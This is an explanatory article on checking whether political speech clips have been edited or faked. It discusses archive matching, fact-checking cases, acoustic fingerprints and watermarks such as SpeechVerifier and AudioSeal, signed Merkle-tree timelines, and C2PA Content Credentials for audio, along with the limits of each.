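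An altered match means the system has found the source, but something in the clip is missing, added or moved. In October 2026, a 17-second clip from a Senate debate in Maine showed Susan Collins naming a man whom an immigration agent had shot, and her opponent, Troy Jackson, apparently correcting her. The transcript published in *Critics Pile On Susan Collins Over Viral Video Clip* (Griffing, 2026) shows that Collins had named the man correctly and that Jackson spoke two minutes later, in answer to the moderator. All the words in the clip match the debate, so only their timing would reveal the edit.

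The published algorithm would handle longer jumps poorly. Skipping the 54 minutes between the passages in the *Panorama* edit of Trump would add a penalty of 1 for each of roughly 324,000 frames, so the program would probably get a lower total by treating one passage as inserted speech. It also moves only forwards through the reference, so it couldn't follow the reordered sentences in Ontario's Reagan advert. Searching for every few seconds of a clip separately would deal with both problems. *VADER* (2023) describes a similar approach for video, which matches fragments to a database of trusted originals. The paper also points out that most edited content isn't misinformation, so when a match shows alterations, a person still has to judge whether they matter.

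If the system finds no match, the clip may be fabricated, the search may have failed, or the archive may lack the event. Shan and Tsai's conclusion that the speaker never made the statement officially to the press holds only if the archive is complete.

Checking a clip against trusted recordings is most informative when the clip supposedly shows a public event. According to *CivicBench* (2026), about 39% of the 1,059 political deepfake videos in one incident database depict scenes such as speeches, debates and press briefings. If several archives cover the supposed event from beginning to end and none contains the words, the clip is very probably false.

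As with the supposed Karen Bass recording, failing to find a match doesn't show whether a private remark is real. In October 2026 an X user posted a 47-second recording of a phone call in which a woman, supposedly at an Ohio mental health centre, said James Talarico had just been discharged. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) had no original to compare it with and relied on statements from the centre, which said it had never treated Talarico, and from Talarico, who said he had never been to Ohio.

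### How fact-checkers find originals

Fact-checkers already make these comparisons by hand. In 2014 a reader asked about a clip in which Barack Obama seemed to say that ordinary people are "too small-minded to govern their own affairs". Jacobson (2014), in *Video of Barack Obama speech circulating on the Internet was edited*, traced the clip to a speech in Brussels and compared its words with the full passage. Obama had been describing a view of power that he opposed. The editor had joined two parts of the speech and hidden the cut behind a change of picture.

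The clip kept circulating after it was corrected. Myth Detector's *Did Barack Obama Say That Ordinary People Are Incapable* reported that it was spreading again in June 2025, and Full Fact's *Viral clip edited to misrepresent Obama’s views on democratic ideals* (2026) rated it false again in October 2026. An automatic search could have linked every new copy to the Brussels speech.

In April 2024, a clip cut to reverse what a senior Indian minister had said about reservations (quotas for disadvantaged groups) led to arrests, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

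Finding the right event is often the slow part. Chandra and colleagues used Google's reverse image search to trace clips for their detector tests. Reverse image search doesn't work for a sound file, or for speech played over an unrelated photograph. In an article by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the researcher Anlen says people who verify clips are less prepared for audio than for video.

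### Official transcripts and broadcast archives

Journalists can find a speech by searching transcripts for a phrase. In May 2025 the White House removed its transcripts of Trump's remarks and offered videos instead (Washington Examiner's *Trump transcripts removed from White House website*). Video is better for comparing sound but harder to search, and Stelter found the selection noticeably incomplete (*The curious case of Trump’s disappearing media transcripts*). The transcripts had been incomplete too. HuffPost counted 29 transcripts for the 146 occasions on which Trump spoke publicly in his first 100 days (quoted in *‘Most Transparent’ White House In History Keeps Majority Of Trump’s Remarks Secret*).

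Other organisations fill some of the gap. Senate Democrats publish transcripts from Factbase, a service of the news outlet Roll Call. A government publication also prints the president's remarks, but about six weeks later, according to a notice on The American Presidency Project's *Remarks with Elon Musk and an Exchange with Reporters* (2025).

A transcript can itself be disputed. In October 2024 the White House press office changed "supporters" to "supporter's" in a remark by Joe Biden about "garbage", which made him seem to criticise one comedian rather than millions of Trump voters. The head of the stenographers' office objected that the press office had no right to edit the text on its own (Madhani and Miller (2024), in *AP sources*). The two words sound the same, so comparing recordings would confirm what Biden said aloud but not which word he meant.

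Broadcasters hold the best recordings of interviews and debates, but most are under copyright, whereas official channels often publish under open licences. An archive limited to open material would therefore contain many prepared speeches and few hostile interviews. A broadcaster could help fill this gap by checking clips for other people against its own footage, without releasing the footage.

A legislature can provide much of what such a system needs. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, for example, has an official Sound Archive with an open licence, and its records name each speaker and mark where each segment starts and ends. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (2026) used recordings of 40 speakers from the archive to test deepfake detectors.

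### Who would run a public archive?

A government has recordings of its own leaders, but it has an interest in leaving embarrassing ones out of an archive. An opposition party has the opposite interest, and many of the president's supporters would distrust an archive run by Senate Democrats even if it were accurate. Viewers who distrust NBC would likewise distrust a "Verified against NBC" label. A university or national library might seem more neutral, but it would still depend on others for most of its recordings.

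Several archives with different owners would be safer than one. If one archive altered or removed a speech, the others would still have the original, and people could see that the copies differed. The archives would also need to add speeches within hours, keep a public record of deletions, and let people play the clip and the original side by side. A viewer who distrusts the organisation could then at least hear for herself that the word "not" had been cut from the clip.

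National leaders would benefit most, because many organisations already record them. A mayor whose speeches nobody keeps would gain little unless her own office published recordings that people could check without an archive.

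## Recordings that carry proof of their own integrity

If no broadcaster keeps a mayor's speeches, her office could publish recordings that listeners can check without an archive. It would compute a short code from each speech and hide the code in the sound. Anyone with a copy could then compute the code again and compare it with the hidden one. The code would have to stay the same when a platform compresses the recording, but change when somebody alters what the mayor said, for example by removing the word "not".

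### Why an ordinary file hash fails

Computer scientists usually check whether a file has changed with a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, one of the most common, turns a file of any size into 256 bits (zeros and ones). Changing a single bit of the file changes about half of those 256, so a matching hash is very strong evidence that nobody has altered the file.

A hash check is too strict for speech on social media. If the mayor's office publishes the hash of a recording of "I do not agree" and a platform then compresses the file, the hash no longer matches, although every word is still there. *SpeechVerifier* compared SHA-256 hashes of original recordings with those of compressed copies, tampered copies and unrelated recordings, and the number of differing bits was about equally large in all three cases. A failed hash check therefore shows only that a copy isn't identical to the original file,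 which is true of nearly every copy in circulation. The hash also has to be distributed separately from the recording, so someone who receives the clip in a chat group needs to know where to find the hash.

Hiding the check in the sound solves the second problem, and researchers tried this long before voice cloning. In *Credibility proof for speech content and speaker verification by fragile watermarking*, Cheng and Lee (2001) divided speech into short frames and made the mark in each frame depend on the sound of the previous one, so that a cut would break the sequence. But small, harmless changes to the sound can also break a fragile mark.

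### From a recording to 256 bits

*SpeechVerifier* replaces the hash with an acoustic fingerprint, a code that should still match after compression but not after tampering. Once its networks are trained, the system prepares a recording in four steps.

1. The speech model wav2vec 2.0 describes each fiftieth of a second with 768 numbers.
2. A second network reads these descriptions forwards and backwards. The system averages the output over windows of 0.4, 1 and 2 seconds, gives each window a weight, and combines them all into one list of 256 numbers.
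3. Each of the 256 numbers becomes one bit, depending on whether it is positive or negative. These bits are the fingerprint.
4. The system divides the recording into 16 equal segments and hides 16 bits of the fingerprint in each.

The researchers trained the second network and its weights on 5,000 recordings from VoxCeleb, the collection of celebrity speech. They made harmless copies of each recording, for example by compressing it, and also tampered copies. For an original o and a harmless copy h, training reduces

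−log [ exp(o·h / τ) / Σ exp(o·k / τ) ].

Each letter except τ stands for a list of 256 numbers, scaled so that o·h is 1 when o and h point in the same direction. The sum over k covers the harmless and tampered copies and the unrelated recordings that the network processes at the same time. In this method, called contrastive training, the result falls as the original's list moves closer to the harmless copy's and away from the others. τ is 0.05, which makes training sensitive to small differences, so raising a similarity by 0.1 makes its term about seven times as large.

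Without the three time scales, the equal error rate (EER) rose from 0.13% to 19.6%. Replacing wav2vec 2.0 with simpler frequency measurements, of the kind Shan and Tsai used to align recordings, raised it only to 0.21%. The team describes its windows as matching phonemes, words and phrases, but even the shortest, at 0.4 seconds, is much longer than a phoneme and can hold a whole word.

Step 4 uses AudioSeal, an audio watermark that researchers at Meta published in 2024 for marking cloned speech. One neural network generates a faint signal carrying 16 bits and adds it to the recording. A second network estimates, for every sample of the sound, whether the mark is present and what the 16 bits are. Averaging these estimates gives the message. The marked speech scored 4.28 on a standard quality measure that goes up to 4.5, so most listeners probably wouldn't notice the mark.

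### The 42-bit threshold

To check a clip, the software computes the fingerprint from the sound and reads the hidden one. It accepts the clip if the two differ in at most 42 of the 256 bits. The team chose this limit using test recordings, to allow for the errors that compression causes in both fingerprints.

The chance that two random codes would meet the threshold is less than one in 10²⁷. Each pair of bits differs with probability ½, so the number of differing bits has a mean of 256 × ½ = 128 and a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The threshold of 42 is 86 below the mean, or almost 11 standard deviations.

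This calculation assumes that the bits are independent, which is unlikely because all 256 come from the same network and the same sound. If they always changed in groups of four, there would be only 64 independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would double to 16, and the chance of an accidental match would be about one in 100 million. Dependence between bits would have to be much stronger than this to make accidental matches a practical problem.

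A more serious limitation is that an edited clip isn't random. If somebody cuts one word from a long recording, most of the sound and hidden bits are still in place, so the two codes could differ in far fewer than 128 bits, and only experiments can show how many.

### Near-perfect results on favourable tests

The researchers tested the system on 500 further VoxCeleb recordings and 500 from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings that they hadn't used in training. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, it accepted 100% of the harmlessly processed VoxCeleb clips and 0% of the tampered ones. On LibriSpeech it accepted 99% of the harmlessly processed clips and 2% of the tampered ones. Its weakest result was an equal error rate of 6% on the shortest splices in LibriSpeech. It also rejected every recording in which cloned speech replaced a tenth of the original, while the detectors RawNet2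 and AASIST did little better than guessing on the same test.

Some of the tests were easier than their names suggest, since the "voice conversion" was only a pitch shift and the text-to-speech system, YourTTS, dated from 2021. But better cloning software wouldn't necessarily defeat the check. However natural a wholly synthetic clip sounds, it fails because it has no hidden code, and an actor's speech converted into the mayor's voice fails for the same reason.

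The same is true of every genuine recording made without the system, including all speeches from before the mayor's office adopted it. A rejection can mean that the clip is fake, that somebody edited a marked recording, or that nobody marked it. A practical tool would have to report "no mark found" separately from "mark found, but the codes don't match". AudioSeal's detector separately estimates whether a mark is present, which would help.

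The lack of very short edits is a bigger gap in the evidence. Even the "minor" deletions, splices and substitutions altered about 10% of a recording, which is two seconds of a 20-second speech. Cutting only "not" from such a speech would move the boundaries between the 16 segments by less than 0.2 seconds. Each segment lasts 1.25 seconds, so most of the hidden bits would probably be readable. To detect the cut, the fingerprint would then have to change by more than 42 bits because of a single word. It may change that much, but these results don't show that it would.

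The harmless processing was also mild. It consisted of MP3 compression at a fairly high quality, saving the file again, resampling, and muting quiet passages, and the networks were trained on all four. The tests didn't include AAC or Opus, which the team names as the formats that Instagram and TikTok use. They also left out added background music and recordings made by holding a phone to a loudspeaker.

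### An honest excerpt fails

*SpeechVerifier* computes one fingerprint for the whole clip, so the check fails when a news programme quotes only part of it. If a mayor publishes 20 seconds and a journalist uses the middle ten, the software compares a fingerprint of those ten seconds with hidden bits that describe all 20.

The software would also misread the hidden bits, because it would divide the excerpt into 16 segments of 0.625 seconds, half as long as the original ones. The first two would both come from the original's fifth segment, the next two from its sixth, and so on. The software is even more likely to reject the excerpt because its networks were trained to treat a recording with half its speech removed as severely tampered with. It cannot distinguish a fair quotation from a misleading cut.

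The mayor's office could divide a long speech into short clips and give each its own code, but there is a limit to how short they can be. Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *LinGuard*, found that AudioSeal needs about 0.3 seconds of slightly noisy speech to deliver 16 bits with no more than one bit in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, a clip's 16 segments would take at least 4.8 seconds. *SpeechVerifier* accepts clips as short as two seconds, which leaves only an eighth of a second for each segment. It can tolerate a much higher error rate, but errors in reading the mark use up part of its allowance of 42 wrong bits.

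### A matching code doesn't show who made it

The public can check recordings without help only if both the fingerprinting program and the watermarking program are public. But a forger can then generate a speech in the mayor's voice, compute its fingerprint and hide that fingerprint in the sound. The fake will pass the check because its hidden fingerprint matches the one computed from the recording. Nothing in the mark connects the recording to the mayor.

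A digital signature supplies that connection. The mayor's office would hold a secret key and publish a matching public key, perhaps on its official website. The office would use the secret key to make a signature for a message, and anyone could use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. Only someone with the secret key can make a valid signature for a new message.

*Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides a complete signature in ten seconds of speech. With its message and error correction, the signature takes up 1,160 bits, compared with AudioSeal's 16. In a test on 1,000 clips, the software could read and verify the signature in 98.3% of untouched recordings and 97.5% of those compressed as MP3s. The watermark lowered sound quality to 3.02 on the 4.5-point scale, while speech marked with AudioSeal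 scored 4.44 on recordings from the same set.

Only the key holder can create a new signature, as Yang and colleagues point out, but a forger may be able to copy an existing one. In their experiment, every clip carried the same signed message, which didn't describe the speech. The places where the bits are hidden are public, so somebody could read the signature from a genuine speech and write it into a fake one, and it would still be valid. To prevent this, the office would have to sign something that depends on the words and the voice, such as a 256-bit fingerprint. This takes up 32 bytes, so it would fit in the 49-byte message used in the experiment.

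Faziludeen and colleagues use a more direct method and sign the words themselves. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and the publisher signs the transcript together with a speaker embedding. A database stores the signature, and the mark hidden in the recording contains a code for finding it. To check a clip, someone reads the code, looks up the signature, transcribes the clip and compares the two transcripts. Removing the word "not" from the clip changes its transcript, so the check fails.

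Their tests of the components were encouraging. The mark hardly affected software that identifies speakers or software that transcribes speech, which had a word error rate of 2.92% with the mark and 2.89% without it. But a signature requires the two transcripts to match exactly, and an average error rate doesn't show how often they do. If compression changed the software's transcription of one word in 500, about 18% of genuine 100-word passages would fail the check. The method also ignores delivery, so a slowed recording like the Pelosi clip could pass the check on the words if the mark survived.

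### A signed timeline

*MERKLESPEECH* (Ono, 2026) addresses the problems of origin and excerpts together. The system divides a speech into two-second chunks, computes a fingerprint for each, combines the fingerprints in a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree), and signs them all with one signature.

Suppose a speech lasts eight seconds and has four chunks. The system hashes each fingerprint together with the chunk's position and a random number that identifies the speech, which gives d₀, d₁, d₂ and d₃. It then hashes these in pairs until one value, the root R, is left:

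h₀₁ = H(d₀, d₁),  h₂₃ = H(d₂, d₃),  R = H(h₀₁, h₂₃).

The mayor's office signs R. To check the third chunk, a listener's software computes d₂ from the sound, gets d₃ and h₀₁ from an online store, and recomputes R. If the result matches the signed root, the chunk belongs to that speech at that position. An hour-long speech would have 1,800 chunks, but checking any one of them takes only 11 other hashes.

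Each chunk also contains a watermark with the speech's identifying number, the chunk's position and a pointer to the signing key. The software produces a timeline showing which parts of a clip passed and why the others failed. An unedited ten-second excerpt could pass except for a fragment at each end, though the software would have to try different starting points to find where the chunks begin. An edit like *Panorama*'s would be easy to spot, because the chunk positions would jump by about 1,640 between Trump's remark about walking to the Capitol and "we fight".

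Ono tested two checks. The attribution check requires only that the software can read the mark and that the mark leads to a validly signed record. The strict check also requires the fingerprint to match the hash tree. Both checks succeeded for 694 of 695 chunks of unprocessed recordings, and neither accepted any of 1.5 million samples of unmarked speech. Their results differed on processed recordings, as the table shows.

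| Processing | Attribution check passed | Strict check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the loudest peaks | 100% | 100% |
| Resampling | 100% | 0% |
| Noise 30 decibels quieter than the speech | 100% | 0% |
| Filter similar to a telephone line | 86% | 0% |
| Noise 20 decibels quieter | 61% | 0% |
| Noise 10 decibels quieter | 0% | 0% |
| Echo | 0% | 0% |

Ono says the strict check's failures are intentional, because it is meant to reveal any change since publication. A chunk that passes only the attribution check came from the mayor's office but has since changed. For clips on social media, this has the same problem as file hashes. A recording that was only resampled and one in which "not" was replaced with "now" could both get the result "issued by the mayor, changed since", and the listener wouldn't know which had happened. The tests didn't include MP3 compression, and their splices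 fell exactly on the boundaries between chunks.

Ono suggests using a more tolerant fingerprint, but that alone wouldn't be enough, because the tree stores a hash of each fingerprint, and a hash changes completely if even one bit of the fingerprint does. The *SpeechVerifier* fingerprint works because the check allows 42 bits to differ. The publisher could instead sign and publish the fingerprints themselves, so that software could count the differing bits. At 32 bytes per chunk, an hour of speech would need about 58 kilobytes, less than many photographs. None of the papers tests this combination, and tests would still need to show that a two-second fingerprint reacts to a single changed word.

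The system also depends on the online store keeping the signed record, called a manifest, available for as long as people may want to check the speech, unless they have kept a copy. Reading the mark in the prototype requires a secret key, so the public would need a decoding program or service from the publisher. The mark is fairly strong, only about 15 decibels quieter than the speech, and Ono measured its effect on quality only by this difference in level, without listening tests.

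### Content Credentials for audio

The most widely used system for signing recordings works on files rather than sound. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose leading members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes an open standard for Content Credentials, which are signed manifests attached to files. A manifest can record who published the file, when, with which tools, what edits they made and whether they used AI. It also contains a hash of the content, so any later change makes the signature invalid.

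The current version of Content Credentials supports MP3, WAV and AIFF audio, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). The source code of *c2pa 0.84.0* shows that in MP3 files the manifest is stored in an ID3 tag, which normally holds a song's title and artist. Software can delete this tag without changing the sound.

The recording or editing tool signs the manifest, and the publisher can add a second signature to identify itself. *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from the news industry standards body IPTC, recommends that news organisations use both signatures. IPTC keeps a list of verified publishers whose certificates the checking software should recognise. A certificate costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars or euros a year. Checking software labels a credential "valid" if nobody has altered it or the content,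 and "trusted" if the signer's certificate is also on C2PA's own list.

Credentials often don't survive an upload. IPTC describes them as "removable by design", because many legitimate tools discard this kind of data. LinkedIn shows an icon on pictures uploaded with a valid credential, but the copies it gives users don't contain the credential, so nobody can check those copies independently. If a platform compresses a recording of a speech and passes on only the sound, listeners have no credential to check.

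As a back-up, the standard lets a publisher keep the manifest in an online registry and find it again through a watermark in the sound or a fingerprint computed from it. C2PA calls the combination "Durable Content Credentials". It reconnects a compressed copy with its manifest, but doesn't prove that the words are the same. Somebody could cut "not" from a speech and leave enough of the watermark for software to link the clip to the original's genuine manifest. Faziludeen and colleagues make the same objection, that the standard protects the information about a recording and not its linguistic content. If the registry also stored the original sound, people could compare the clip with it, as they can with an archive.

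Use of the standard is growing, though mostly for pictures and video. France Télévisions signs the video files of its daily news programmes, and Sony sells a camcorder that can sign what it records. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to AI-generated material. TikTok reads credentials to label AI-generated uploads and joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA (2026)). By mid-May, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* mentions audio professionals among those using credentials, but IPTC's list of public examples includes no radio station and no politician's office. A specification for live streams exists, but as of July nobody was using it in regular production.

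An intact credential doesn't show that an edit is fair. If the BBC had signed its *Panorama* documentary, the 12-second clip of Trump's rearranged speech would have carried a valid signature, because the BBC did publish it. The credential could have listed that an editor cut the footage, but it wouldn't have shown that the cut joined passages almost 55 minutes apart unless the BBC chose to include that.

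### Marking real speech and marking synthetic speech

Laws on labelling AI content have encouraged companies to mark synthetic speech, whereas the mayor's office would mark genuine speech. Because the office's mark would give listeners a reason to trust a recording, an attacker would want to copy or forge it. With synthetic speech, the attacker wants to remove the warning mark or use a cloning program that never adds one.

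A watermark in synthetic speech can also identify the customer who generated it. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) describes a system that gives each registered user of a speech generator a different code and hides it in everything that user generates. A mark like this in the Biden robocall could have let ElevenLabs trace the recording to Paul Carpenter's account.

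If a genuine speech loses its mark, people lose evidence that it is real, whereas a clone without its mark looks like any other recording. A missing mark proves little, since most real recordings have none and many cloning programs don't add one. A politician who wanted to discredit a real leaked recording could also add a false watermark that identifies it as AI-generated, and a platform might label it accordingly.

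Independent tests have found large differences in how well audio watermarks survive processing. According to Ono's summary of these tests, neural codecs and machine-learning programs for sound enhancement can severely weaken marks added to finished recordings. People use such software for ordinary tasks like cleaning up a noisy clip, so a genuine recording could lose its proof without anyone attacking it. A watermark that usually survives MP3 compression may therefore still be lost when a clip is processed in other ways online.

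A stronger watermark is generally more audible or carries less information. Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the European Commission, concluded that no single method meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. They recommend combining signed metadata, watermarks and forensic detection. That should catch more synthetic recordings than any one method, but if a forger uses software that adds neither signed metadata nor a watermark, only forensic detection can catch the fake.

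Most suppliers keep their watermarking methods secret because, as IPTC warns, people can easily reverse-engineer a watermark once its method is public. A voter then has to rely on the supplier's checking service instead of running the check herself. Signing a fingerprint would reduce this problem for genuine speech, because a forger who knew how the mark works still couldn't sign a new fingerprint. An attacker could still erase the mark, but that would only leave the clip unverified.

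### What a public figure could sign

The simplest step for a politician's office is to sign the recordings on its own website and keep the originals there. The signature wouldn't verify a compressed copy, but journalists could compare the copy with the signed original. Later, the office could add a signed fingerprint to the sound so that the public could check copies directly. The office would have to protect its secret key, since anyone who stole it could issue fakes with a valid signature until the office withdrew the key.

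People outside the speaker's office make most recordings of a public speech, so a mark that the office later adds to its own file won't be in a broadcaster's footage or an audience member's video. Shahid and Roy (2023) designed TalkLock to let speakers protect a live speech even when audience members record it. Methods like this could cover rallies and press conferences, but they need the speaker's cooperation, so a secretly recorded private conversation would still have no mark.

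A signature also doesn't prove that the politician spoke. Melania Trump could validly sign the audiobook that ElevenLabs made with a clone of her voice, because she approved it. The credential should disclose the use of AI, but the signature only confirms that the key holder issued the file.

Signing could make genuine leaks easier to deny. A senator whose office signs every speech could dismiss a damaging real recording because it has no signature. IPTC hopes people will eventually treat missing credentials as a reason for doubt, and C2PA already advises caution. That advice makes some sense for a clip presented as coming from the senator's official channel, which should be signed, but not for a secretly recorded remark, which she wouldn't have signed even if she said it.
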